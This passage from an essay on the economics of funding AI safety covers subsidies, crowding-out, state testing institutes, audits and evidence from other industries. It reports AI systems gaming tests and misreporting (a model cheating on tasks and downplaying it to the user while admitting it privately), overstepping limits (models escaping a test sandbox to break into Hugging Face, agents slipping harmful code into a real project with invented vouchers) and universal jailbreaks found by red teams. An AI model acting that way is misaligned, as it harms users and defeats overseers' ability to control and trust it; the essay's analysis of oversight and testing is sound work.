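The government spends about 5.1, and everyone except the developer ends up worse off. The client pays less in the second period, when the developer has to match its rival's low fee and the subsidy brings the net payment down to 0.3. But the client has learned less by then, so adapting the model costs it more and use is still lower than without the subsidy.

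When learning is weak, the same subsidy can benefit everyone. If k is 0.06, the developer switches from Defend to Harvest and stops restricting openness. It was already charging the high fee, so the client's net payment falls from 2.5 to 2.0. Use more than doubles in both periods. The client and its users gain, the rival wins a customer, and the first developer earns more from the extra use than it loses when the client leaves. In this example the gains are many times larger than the cost of the subsidy, but Xu and colleagues don't prove that such gains always exceed it.

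In the illustration, each switch happens only in a narrow range of k. With this subsidy, k can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.255 in the model. The harmful switch happens only between about 0.180 and 0.187, and the helpful one between about 0.050 and 0.066. For all other values, the fee does not change and the client receives the whole subsidy.

That offers limited reassurance, because it follows from letting the developer choose between only two fees. A developer that could raise its fee a little would probably take a little of the subsidy, like the monopolist in the first example. Xu and colleagues list a continuous range of fees as an extension still to be studied. Their result shows that a fee can rise by more than the subsidy, but gives little idea of how often it would.

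### What carries over to safety work

Xu and colleagues study subsidies for using models, not for making them safer, and they hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so their results can't show whether a developer would test it more or less.

A developer can still respond by changing terms the government isn't monitoring. In Tsoy's model, it is sometimes better to subsidise clients to do their own safety training. A developer might respond by charging those clients more, or by giving them less of the documentation they need to do the training well. Xu and colleagues think subsidy conditions may have to cover both fees and openness, because a limit on one leaves the developer free to change the other, but they haven't shown that such conditions would work.

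Paying the developer directly doesn't avoid the problem. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models subsidies like those in several Chinese cities, where local governments cover part of computing costs, up to half in Shenzhen and up to 30 per cent in Beijing. In the paper, the developer charges competing clients one fee to retrain its model on their data and another to run the retrained model. The government pays part of the computing cost of retraining.

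In Qian and colleagues' analysis, the subsidy lowers the retraining fee, so clients use more data and their products improve. Consumers always gain, so the developer doesn't absorb all the money. But the developer's profit always rises too, and its clients can lose if computing is expensive, because the developer may charge them more to run the retrained model. The consumers' gain exceeds the public cost only when computing and data preparation are cheap enough and the subsidy isn't too generous. Qian and colleagues measure quality by how useful the product is, which may have little to do with whether it is safe for other people.

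### Spending that would have happened anyway

One objection is that outside money for safety work only frees up the developers' own money. Developers already have commercial reasons to care about safety, because failures damage a company's reputation and can bring lawsuits or new laws. On this argument, a developer will spend on safety until another pound spent there earns no more than another pound spent on capability work. Some people in the field made this argument in September 2026 and concluded that outsiders who pay for commercially useful safety work achieve roughly nothing.

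Suppose that when a developer's models receive £S million of safety work, another pound of it is worth 60/S pounds to the company, while another pound of capability work is worth £1.50. The developer stops adding safety work at £40 million, where 60/S equals 1.5. If the government then provides £10 million worth of the same tests, the developer does best by spending only £30 million itself. The total is still £40 million, so additionality is zero. Clients in Tsoy's model cut back for the same reason when the developer does more. If the government publishes its results, every developer that can use them may move money from testing to capability work.

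In this example, the developer cuts its own work by as much as the government provides, up to £40 million. Small programmes add nothing to the total because they can't get past the point where the developer has nothing left to cut. Public money on its present scale may never reach that point for work the developers want done.

Much depends on the form of the payment, though. Instead of providing a fixed amount of testing, the government could pay a third of the cost of every test. A pound of safety work would then cost the developer 67p, which would have earned it £1 in capability work. The developer would add safety work until the benefit of another pound's worth, 60/S, fell to £1, which happens at £60 million. The government would pay £20 million of that and the developer would still pay £40 million, so all the public money would add to safety spending. With a different relation between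 spending and benefit, the developer's own contribution could rise or fall.

The argument also fails for work that no developer would fund, since there is no private spending to displace and all of the money is additional. Its proponents accept this. They think the argument applies much less to research aimed specifically at extreme risks, and they favour ambitious alignment research and methods for verifying treaties over projects that a company might well produce itself within a few months. Their position is therefore compatible with the argument from spillovers, which also concerns research that no single developer would pay for. Developers might still cut other safety spending once they had the results, but only to the extent that the results served the same purpose.

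It is hard to say how much publicly funded work replaces developers' own work and how much adds to it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, developers and non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done. The more of it developers do, the more likely an outside project is to overlap with theirs. Overlapping projects don't always save a developer work, though. A developer can use an outside team's fix instead of making its own, but if the team finds a new flaw, the developer has more to fix.

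The line also moves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models used a previously unknown software flaw during an internal test of their hacking skills to escape their isolated environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI promised strict controls on such testing during repairs.

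A failure like that makes containment research more valuable to a developer. In the example, if another pound of safety work became worth 90/S pounds, the developer would spend £60 million of its own money instead of £40 million. A grant for containment research might therefore have mostly added to total spending on that research in 2025, but displaced the developer's own spending a year later. OpenAI's response fits the idea that commercial interest sets the level of safety effort, but also the simpler explanation that the company learned of a danger it had underestimated.

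The strict form of the argument assumes that developers spend on safety only for commercial return. But its proponents think some developers may also spend a little on preventing catastrophe for its own sake, and that staff who care about safety may do better work than the company's interests require. If so, a developer might put some of the money it saves from government funding into other safety work.

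### Failures that create pressure

The same people also make a claim that would weaken the case for some safety money even if developers never cut their budgets in response to a grant. They argue that visible failures frighten companies, governments and the public, who then demand more safety effort. As that effort reduces failures, people relax and effort falls again. If this is right, money that prevents visible failures also removes the pressure that would have produced other safety work, including regulation.

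How much of the money is absorbed depends on how strongly companies and governments react to failures. Suppose that with no safety spending there would be ten visible failures a year, that every £10 million spent prevents one, and that each failure leads companies and governments to spend another £10 million. Spending then settles at £50 million, with five failures. If an outside funder adds £10 million, failures fall to 4.5 and the spending they provoke falls to £45 million. Total spending is then £55 million, so half of the new money is additional.

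In general, each pound of outside money raises the total by 1/(1 + αβ), where α is the effort that one failure provokes and β is the number of failures that one unit of effort prevents. With this kind of reaction, outside money always adds something, but it may add very little if people react strongly.

If the public acted as a true thermostat, it would demand more effort whenever it saw more than five failures a year and lose interest whenever it saw fewer. The total would always return to £50 million, so the outside £10 million would displace £10 million of other effort. The claim that the money achieves nothing depends on a reaction of this kind, but the public seems unlikely to have such a precise tolerance for failure. Proponents of the claim grant that real reactions come late and in jumps, and can overshoot.

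The Hugging Face breach gives the claim some support. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company called the incident a "warning shot". Three months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Britain's Budget funded a new unit to investigate rogue AI agents. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

The breach also undermines part of the claim, because it happened during a test of what the models could do. Safety work can increase the number of visible failures as well as reduce it, since testing dangerous abilities can cause failures and reveal others that would have gone unnoticed.

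Some who hold this view argue that preventing failures may be slightly harmful while models are still too weak to take over the world, because those failures are survivable and could frighten governments into a treaty. On that reasoning, developers should hold back some methods of containing their models until the models are more dangerous. They admit that nobody may know when models have become dangerous enough, and that tolerating small failures might instead prompt the work that prevents larger ones.

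A government would find this advice hard to follow. The Hugging Face breach exposed internal data and users' credentials, and a worse failure could kill people. Officials who knowingly let such failures happen would also be relying on a political response that might never come. They could raise the alarm with less harm by paying for tests under controlled conditions and publishing the results.

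## The case for paying outside testers and researchers instead

A government that doesn't trust developers to spend its money on safety can instead pay outsiders to test their models and do safety research. Developers then have no government money to divert, but they may still do more safety work if outsiders show customers how safe each model is, find flaws the companies missed, or publish methods that any developer can use.

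Suppose a developer could make its model much harder to misuse for £4 million, and its clients would pay £6 million more for such a model. The clients can't check whether the developer has done the work, so they pay nothing extra and the developer doesn't do it. The government could cover the £4 million, but it would have the same trouble checking. If it instead spent £1 million on a test that clients trust, the developer would spend its own £4 million to earn the extra £6 million. Tsoy's model leaves out this effect of trusted tests on developers' spending.

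The example only works if clients care about the result, and they may not if the harm falls on strangers. It also requires the government to publish the result, because an institute that reports only to the developer gives clients no new reason to pay.

### How a state institute tests a model

AISI and CAISI work in much the same way:

1. The institute chooses a model. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it concentrated on those likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.
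2. The developer grants access, usually before release. It does so voluntarily, and neither institute can compel it.
3. Evaluators measure what the model can do. Developers supply versions with weaker safeguards for this, so that refusals don't hide the model's abilities.
4. A red team, which plays the part of an attacker, tries to get past the safeguards. It looks above all for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on many forbidden requests without a redesign for each.
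5. The red team tells the developer what it found. The developer reproduces the attack, changes its safeguards and hands the model back for another round.
6. The developer decides whether to release the model, and often summarises the results in a system card, a public report on the model's abilities and risks.

The British testers get much more access than customers do. In 2025 OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and internal policy guidance, according to CyberScoop. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says such non-public tools and details have improved the institute's evaluations.

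For the GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, AISI had even more access. OpenAI screens conversations with a fast classifier that picks out dangerous subjects and a slower model that judges whether to block the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI could read the slower model's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and see the classifier's labels in real time. A criminal would have none of this access, so AISI can probably break a safeguard faster than an equally skilled criminal could.

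### Flaws and repairs in 2026

AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its skill. Some attacks let it work through long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

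OpenAI also had four private red-teaming organisations test the safeguards for more than a month. It used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which would cost about $1 million at a rental price of $1.50 an hour. The best attack from the search succeeded on 10 per cent of hacking tasks at first and on none after repairs. AISI still got past the safeguards every time, which suggests that it added something OpenAI's other testing had not, though some of its rounds may have come before those repairs were complete.

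AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in the previous model, GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, so the repairs probably fix specific jailbreaks more than the general weakness that allows them. There are signs of slower, broader progress. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6, refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. It is unclear how much of either improvement OpenAI would have made without AISI.

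Some of AISI's findings don't require a fix but help anyone who uses the model. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, machine learning tasks with impossibly high target scores to see whether it would cheat. The model often cheated and played this down in its message to the user, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning therefore worked much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. A bank or a rival developer can act on that finding without paying for the experiment, as supporters of the spillover argument hope.

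Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 had a different cause. Researchers at Amazon found a way round the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of this and put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

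In this case a company did the testing, and the government pushed for a repair by stopping sales. It isn't clear that the effort was well directed. Anthropic says that much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, and that the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. Anthropic has an interest in calling the flaw minor, but if it is right, the government got a fast repair of a flaw that hardly mattered.

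### The American centre

CAISI has shown that it can find serious flaws. In 2025 it discovered two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on the web. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that year.

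In May 2026 CAISI, which already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, reached new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by then, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

Yet the public sees little of this work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. It also reports that the developers' system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, so one would expect it to find more. But CAISI may also have found flaws that it can't discuss.

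The halt was not complete. In July the AI Security Institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But clients would need assessments of American models to learn about American developers, and for those the halt matters more than the budget. CAISI can still help a developer fix its safeguards in private, but a company that controls the release of its own test results will seldom publish the bad ones. When Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was coming back, Anthropic itself told the public that CAISI considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

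A state tester is independent of the developers but not of the government, which may want its own country's companies to look good, and money would not solve this. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into his job. Transformer attributes the move partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

### What published ratings did elsewhere

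No one has measured whether publishing safety tests makes AI models safer. The best evidence comes from other industries, but the most famous piece of it has not held up.

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades of A, B or C to display to customers. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California before and after the change. They found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. People cited the result for years as proof that disclosure works. Using better data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that illness fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck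 Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards.

The evidence from drinking water is stronger. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report each year on whether their water met federal standards, and the larger ones had to mail the report to every customer. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. Mailing the reports cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Suppliers take many of the samples themselves, so some of the drop could come from choosing samples that were more likely to pass.

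Hardly anyone can switch to a different water company, so the reports must have worked mostly through complaints, embarrassment or fear of the regulator. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because clients won't pay much to prevent harm to strangers, and the pressure to prevent it would have to come from publicity.

Car crash tests show how a safety rating can mislead. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, ran a crash test on the passenger's front corner of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for a crash at the driver's front corner. Only one protected the passenger well enough to earn the same rating. Manufacturers had strengthened the side that the institute tested. A developer that blocks the jailbreaks on AISI's list is doing something similar, and AISI's practice of returning with new jailbreaks is the best defence against this.

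### The Alignment Project

Testing shows how good safety work is, but improving it also takes research. AISI leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI models under human control. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon also offered computing credits.

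In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 projects and said that new partners, including OpenAI with about £5.6 million, had brought total funding to £27 million. If the whole sum went to those 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, but some of it may be for later rounds. The programme's launch terms also offered companies private venture capital for commercial alignment products, alongside the grants for researchers.

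Under this approach, frontier developers pay outside testers and researchers. This partly solves the free-rider problem, because a shared fund splits the cost of exploratory research among contributors and makes the results available to everyone. However, a developer that gives nothing can still read the papers. Contributors might also cut their own research budgets to pay for their contributions, or steer the fund towards work they find convenient. The sums are too small for either effect to matter much so far.

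In December 2026 the first awards were less than ten months old, so it was too soon to expect them to have changed any model. Academic research is slow, and a method that takes three years to develop may arrive after the models it was designed for are no longer in use. A £450,000 grant also buys little computing power by a frontier developer's standards. The fund is better suited to theory and experiments on small models than to work that needs the largest ones.

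### Displacement, access and staff

If AISI tests a model for free, a developer might do less testing itself. OpenAI still uses private red teams and its own automated search, and it has more repairs to do each time AISI reports a jailbreak. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, although it knew that governments would test the model. But it did so by moving staff from other teams, and what they stopped doing is unknown. These examples show that government testing hasn't completely replaced developers' own work, but not whether OpenAI would have hired a fifth red team if AISI didn't exist.

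Developers support government testing. OpenAI, for example, argues that the federal government should lead the evaluation of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. The company might want the scrutiny, or it might find one federal tester easier to deal with than fifty states.

The more serious weakness is that voluntary access can end. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported later that month that AISI would lose access to new models from both companies. The White House had asked the companies to withhold the models, according to LBC's *White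 House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, but changed its mind in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. bdnews24's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes the outcome as permission for American developers to share models early, which does not oblige them to do so.

AISI was the best-funded institute of its kind, but for some weeks its funding did not get it access to Anthropic's latest Claude model. Later testing can still find flaws, but Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute loses the chance to test while the developer can still change the safeguards before launch.

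Outside tests can also give developers good reason to be wary. In one set of hacking tests, AISI gave the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Ticong reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human reviewer rejected the code. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, notes that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment.

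The incident did produce knowledge. Anthropic then ran simulations in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent, though it warns that these figures don't predict behaviour in the real world. Embarrassment over the incident probably played some part in the attention Anthropic gave the problem.

The state also risks training testers whom developers then hire, because public salaries can't match what a frontier developer pays. Part of the institute's budget then subsidizes training for the companies, though a former AISI tester may improve safety at OpenAI more than he could have from outside. Some people still choose government work. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models, is head of AI safety at CAISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) profiles Xander Davies,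 the leader of AISI's red team, who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Institutes that depend on people like them will do well only while the work stays interesting and the government doesn't obstruct it.

### Auditors that developers pay for

Governments could avoid the expense by making developers hire the testers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: internal safeguards, a team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that hears from both. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31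 December.

The companies that signed the accord have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for their internal controls. Auditors will therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to check are due. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* adds that companies need not publish the results. Clients therefore can't use the accord to find out which model is safer.

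*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that shows what can happen when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire someone to measure their pollution every year. The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants, about half of which kept this system. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, it also paid the auditors more for accuracy.

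Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money and how much from the repeat measurements. AI auditors also have more room to be generous than pollution auditors, because they have no legal limit to check against and no meter to measure with.

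*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills in Congress that would go further than the accord. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What a developer must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |
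| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A licence requirement before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the case for public testing. It would give the kind of work AISI does a legal basis, so that developers could not decline it, and it would cover models that a company uses only internally. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the recent pace a developer could release several generations of models in that time.

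For the other two bills, much depends on who picks the verification organisation and who can punish it. If the developer chooses and the regulator never checks, the result may resemble Gujarat's old system. Licences would help, because a lenient auditor could lose its licence. According to The Next Web, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would not have required evaluators to be licensed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Officials could then repeat the auditors' measurements, but only if the government employed people able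 to do so.

Illinois has already passed a law, SB 315, that requires outside audits of whether the largest developers follow their own safety policies, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explains. This gives auditors a definite standard to check against, but a developer can easily pass if its policy is undemanding.

Congress could also copy the Gujarat arrangement, charging developers a fee and letting the regulator assign the auditors. Taxpayers would pay little, and developers couldn't pick a lenient auditor. But few people can test a frontier model well, and even auditors chosen at random would often be people who have worked for a developer or would like to.

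## Evidence on how much public money adds and how much sellers keep

Economists have measured what companies do with public money in several industries, though not in frontier AI. Some study whether companies that receive research grants cut their own research budgets, and others study how much of a higher government payment for subsidised health insurance reaches patients. The answers vary widely in both fields, and the reasons they vary are a better guide to AI than any single estimate.

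### Grants to small firms

The most discouraging result comes from America's Small Business Innovation Research programme, which requires large federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for small firms. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, Wallsten compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for development awards between 1990 and 1992. Firms that already do a lot of research win more awards, so a simple comparison would credit the programme with research it hadn't caused. Wallsten therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much public money a firm gets but has no other link to its research plans. He chose the total award budget of the agencies to which each firm could apply. Agencies have to spend that budget, so firms in well-funded fields tend to win more awards.

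Each award of about $500,000 led the winner to cut its own research spending by about $530,000, so the winner's total research spending fell slightly. The awards had no effect on employment.

This estimate is much less certain than it looks. Wallsten had only 81 observations, because only listed companies have to disclose their research spending. By the usual statistical standard, his data are consistent with any cut between about $80,000 and $980,000 per award, so the programme may have displaced anything from a sixth of its money to nearly twice that money. Listed companies can also raise funds more easily than most small firms, so they probably needed the awards least.

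Wallsten blames the way agencies chose the winners. The programme's rules told officials to look for technical merit and commercial potential, as a private investor would. Agencies that follow such rules will often pay for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, and can then point to their success. Congress's auditors did not catch the problem because they surveyed only the winners. A project with poor commercial prospects and wide public benefits is the kind that needs a subsidy, yet in 1992 the auditors asked whether the Defense Department should give more weight to commercial sales, since fewer of its projects had reached the market.

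Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the same programme at the Department of Energy and reached a much more favourable conclusion. Officials there rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so if they later fare differently, the award is probably the cause.

The small early-stage awards, usually about $150,000, made a large difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), put a firm's chance of later raising venture capital at 19 per cent with an award and 10 per cent without. The National Academies, citing Howell's study, report that an award also raised a firm's patents, weighted by citations, by at least 30 per cent. The effects were stronger among firms short of cash.

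The later awards, of about $1 million, had almost no effect beyond a small increase in patents. Almost 40 per cent of the early winners didn't apply for a later award, and many of those firms already had venture capital. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell adds that awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them.

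Wallsten and Howell therefore disagree less than they appear to. Wallsten studied the later awards, and his spending figures come from listed companies. Howell also found little benefit from later awards or from awards to bigger firms. But she measured patents, revenue and fundraising, not what firms spent on research, so her results can't show how much each early grant added to that spending.

Most American states give tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. Howell and four colleagues found that these credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18 per cent but created no detectable increase in new high-tech firms or jobs, partly because company insiders and founders' relatives described investments they would have made anyway as "angel" investments. A tax credit for safety research would give developers a similar reason to look for existing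 work that fits the description.

Recent reviews still support a role for the small-business programme, but a fairly narrow one. Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) argue that it suits small, well-defined and risky technologies with large benefits to outsiders, and find that the firms it backs pursue very different strategies from venture-backed firms. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) links the Energy Department's programme to thin private markets and long development times. Frontier AI has neither, though some kinds of safety research may have both.

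### Defence research

The best evidence that public money can increase private research spending comes from defence. Defence research budgets rise and fall mostly with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and much less with the prospects of particular companies. American spending, for example, fell after the Cold War and rose again after the attacks of September 2001. Some industries also depend on this money far more than others, as aerospace does compared with textiles. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) predicts how much public money each industry would get from the national defence research budget and the industry's usual share of it, then examines what companies spent on research the following year.

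The first set of data covers 26 industries in 26 countries between 1987 and 2009. When public research money for an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies spent about 5 per cent more of their own. In a second set, covering more than 12,000 French firms, the increase was 1.2 per cent. These firms' own spending was much larger than their subsidies, so an extra euro from the government still led a firm to spend about €0.85 more of its own.

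These results differ greatly from Wallsten's. Suppose the developer that had set aside £40 million for testing receives £10 million from the government. Its total spending on testing would be £39.4 million if it behaved like the firms Wallsten studied, and £58.5 million if it behaved like the French firms.

Moretti and colleagues give several reasons why public money might have this effect. Private projects can also use laboratories the government paid for and knowledge scientists gained on government contracts. Some firms can't borrow enough for the research they want to do. One firm's discoveries may also make research more worthwhile for others in its industry.

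The French estimate is imprecise too, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about €0.12 in the firm's own spending to a rise of about €1.80. It also comes largely from industries unlike AI. Aerospace and other transport equipment firms received more than half of the defence money. Software and data firms were the second largest group in the French survey, but only 115 of them received a defence subsidy in 36 years.

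A more basic worry is that a war may lead companies to expect more military orders and do more research for that reason. Moretti and colleagues tested this in several ways, and in one test they found no visible connection between military purchases other than research and companies' research spending. They can't rule the problem out, but it doesn't seem to explain their results. If the same holds for AI, a government that buys models for office work shouldn't expect those purchases to lead the developer to do more research of any kind.

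They also estimate that the $11.3 billion the US government spends on its research tax credit raises total research by $14.2 billion, while the same sum in direct grants would raise it by $30.7 billion. They stress that these figures are very uncertain.

Part of the difference between the defence results and Wallsten's may come from who chooses the research. A defence ministry often pays for work that has no civilian customer, so the company has no spending of its own to withdraw. The firms Wallsten studied proposed their own commercial projects. By this reasoning, a government should specify the safety work it wants rather than ask developers for proposals.

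But evidence from the US Air Force suggests the opposite. The Air Force ran small-business competitions on narrow topics, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need. Howell and her colleagues found that winning an open competition made a firm more likely to supply its technology to the military, raise venture capital and file patents. Winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these. The open competitions attracted newer firms, which explains some of the difference, but firms that entered both kinds also gained more from the open ones. An AI developer may know of dangers in its models that no official would think to put in a contract. An open competition would let it propose work on them, but the government would have to judge whether the developer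 was going to do that work anyway.

### Researchers' pay

A company can spend more on research without doing more of it if the extra money goes to higher wages. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists can't grow quickly. Using US survey data on pay, he found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

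The effect also reaches employers who get no public money, because they must pay the higher wages. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety for £200,000 each, and the government provides another £20 million to hire safety researchers. All other employers keep their combined budget fixed at £200 million. The table shows the outcome for different assumptions about how much the supply of researchers responds to pay.

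| Extra researchers for each 1 per cent rise in pay | Pay | Working on public money | Working for everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £220,000 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 per cent | £213,000 | 94 | 938 | 1,032 |
| 2 per cent | £206,000 | 97 | 969 | 1,066 |
| As many as employers want at current pay | £200,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

In the first row, the government pays for 91 researchers, but no more safety work is done than before. In general, if the supply of researchers grows by e per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay, about e/(1 + e) of the extra spending goes to extra researchers and the rest to higher pay. If developers raise their budgets to keep their staff, pay rises further, and universities and public institutes lose people instead.

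Later evidence is more favourable to subsidies. *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment* (Thomson and Jensen, 2013) covered 25 countries and found that employment of research workers responded to tax support at least as strongly as earlier studies had found for research spending. If most of the money had gone on higher pay, employment should have responded less than spending. In France, Moretti and colleagues found that research employment rose roughly in line with research spending, though this comparison doesn't rule out other causes as well as their main estimates do. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2013) did find higher pay in the Netherlands, where researchers' pay rose by about 2 per cent when the share of the wage covered by tax relief rose by a tenth.

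Goolsbee's correction may therefore be too large for ordinary research, which draws on many kinds of engineer. It is more plausible for a small speciality, at least until universities have trained more people. Even if the French results were 50 per cent too high, each public euro would still have led to about €1.23 of total research, so higher pay alone would not mean that public money had crowded out private research.

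### What companies take from universities

Public money can also influence a company through the research and training it pays for elsewhere. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied American listed companies that did research and held patents between 1980 and 2015. They separated the effects of universities' scientific papers, inventions and doctoral graduates. Because new technology can stimulate both university and company research, cause and effect are hard to tell apart. They therefore used changes in research agencies' budgets predicted from the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees responsible for those budgets.

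University papers had little effect on companies' research, but university inventions reduced it. When the number of university patents relevant to a company rose by one standard deviation (a fairly large change), the company's own patents fell by about 51 per cent and its publications by about 33 per cent. It also employed about 8 per cent fewer leading scientists, and its profits fell. Arora and colleagues think this may be because start-ups turn university inventions into rival products.

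Trained people had the opposite effect. A similar rise in the number of relevant doctoral dissertations increased a company's patents by about 53 per cent, its publications by about 22 per cent and its employment of leading scientists by about 9 per cent. Companies at the technological frontier gained more from trained people than other companies did, and cut back less in response to university inventions.

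These results depend on how well Arora and colleagues could tell which research was relevant to which company. For example, they used software to compare the text of dissertations with that of a company's patents. The results also leave out start-ups, so they may miss much of the benefit of university research.

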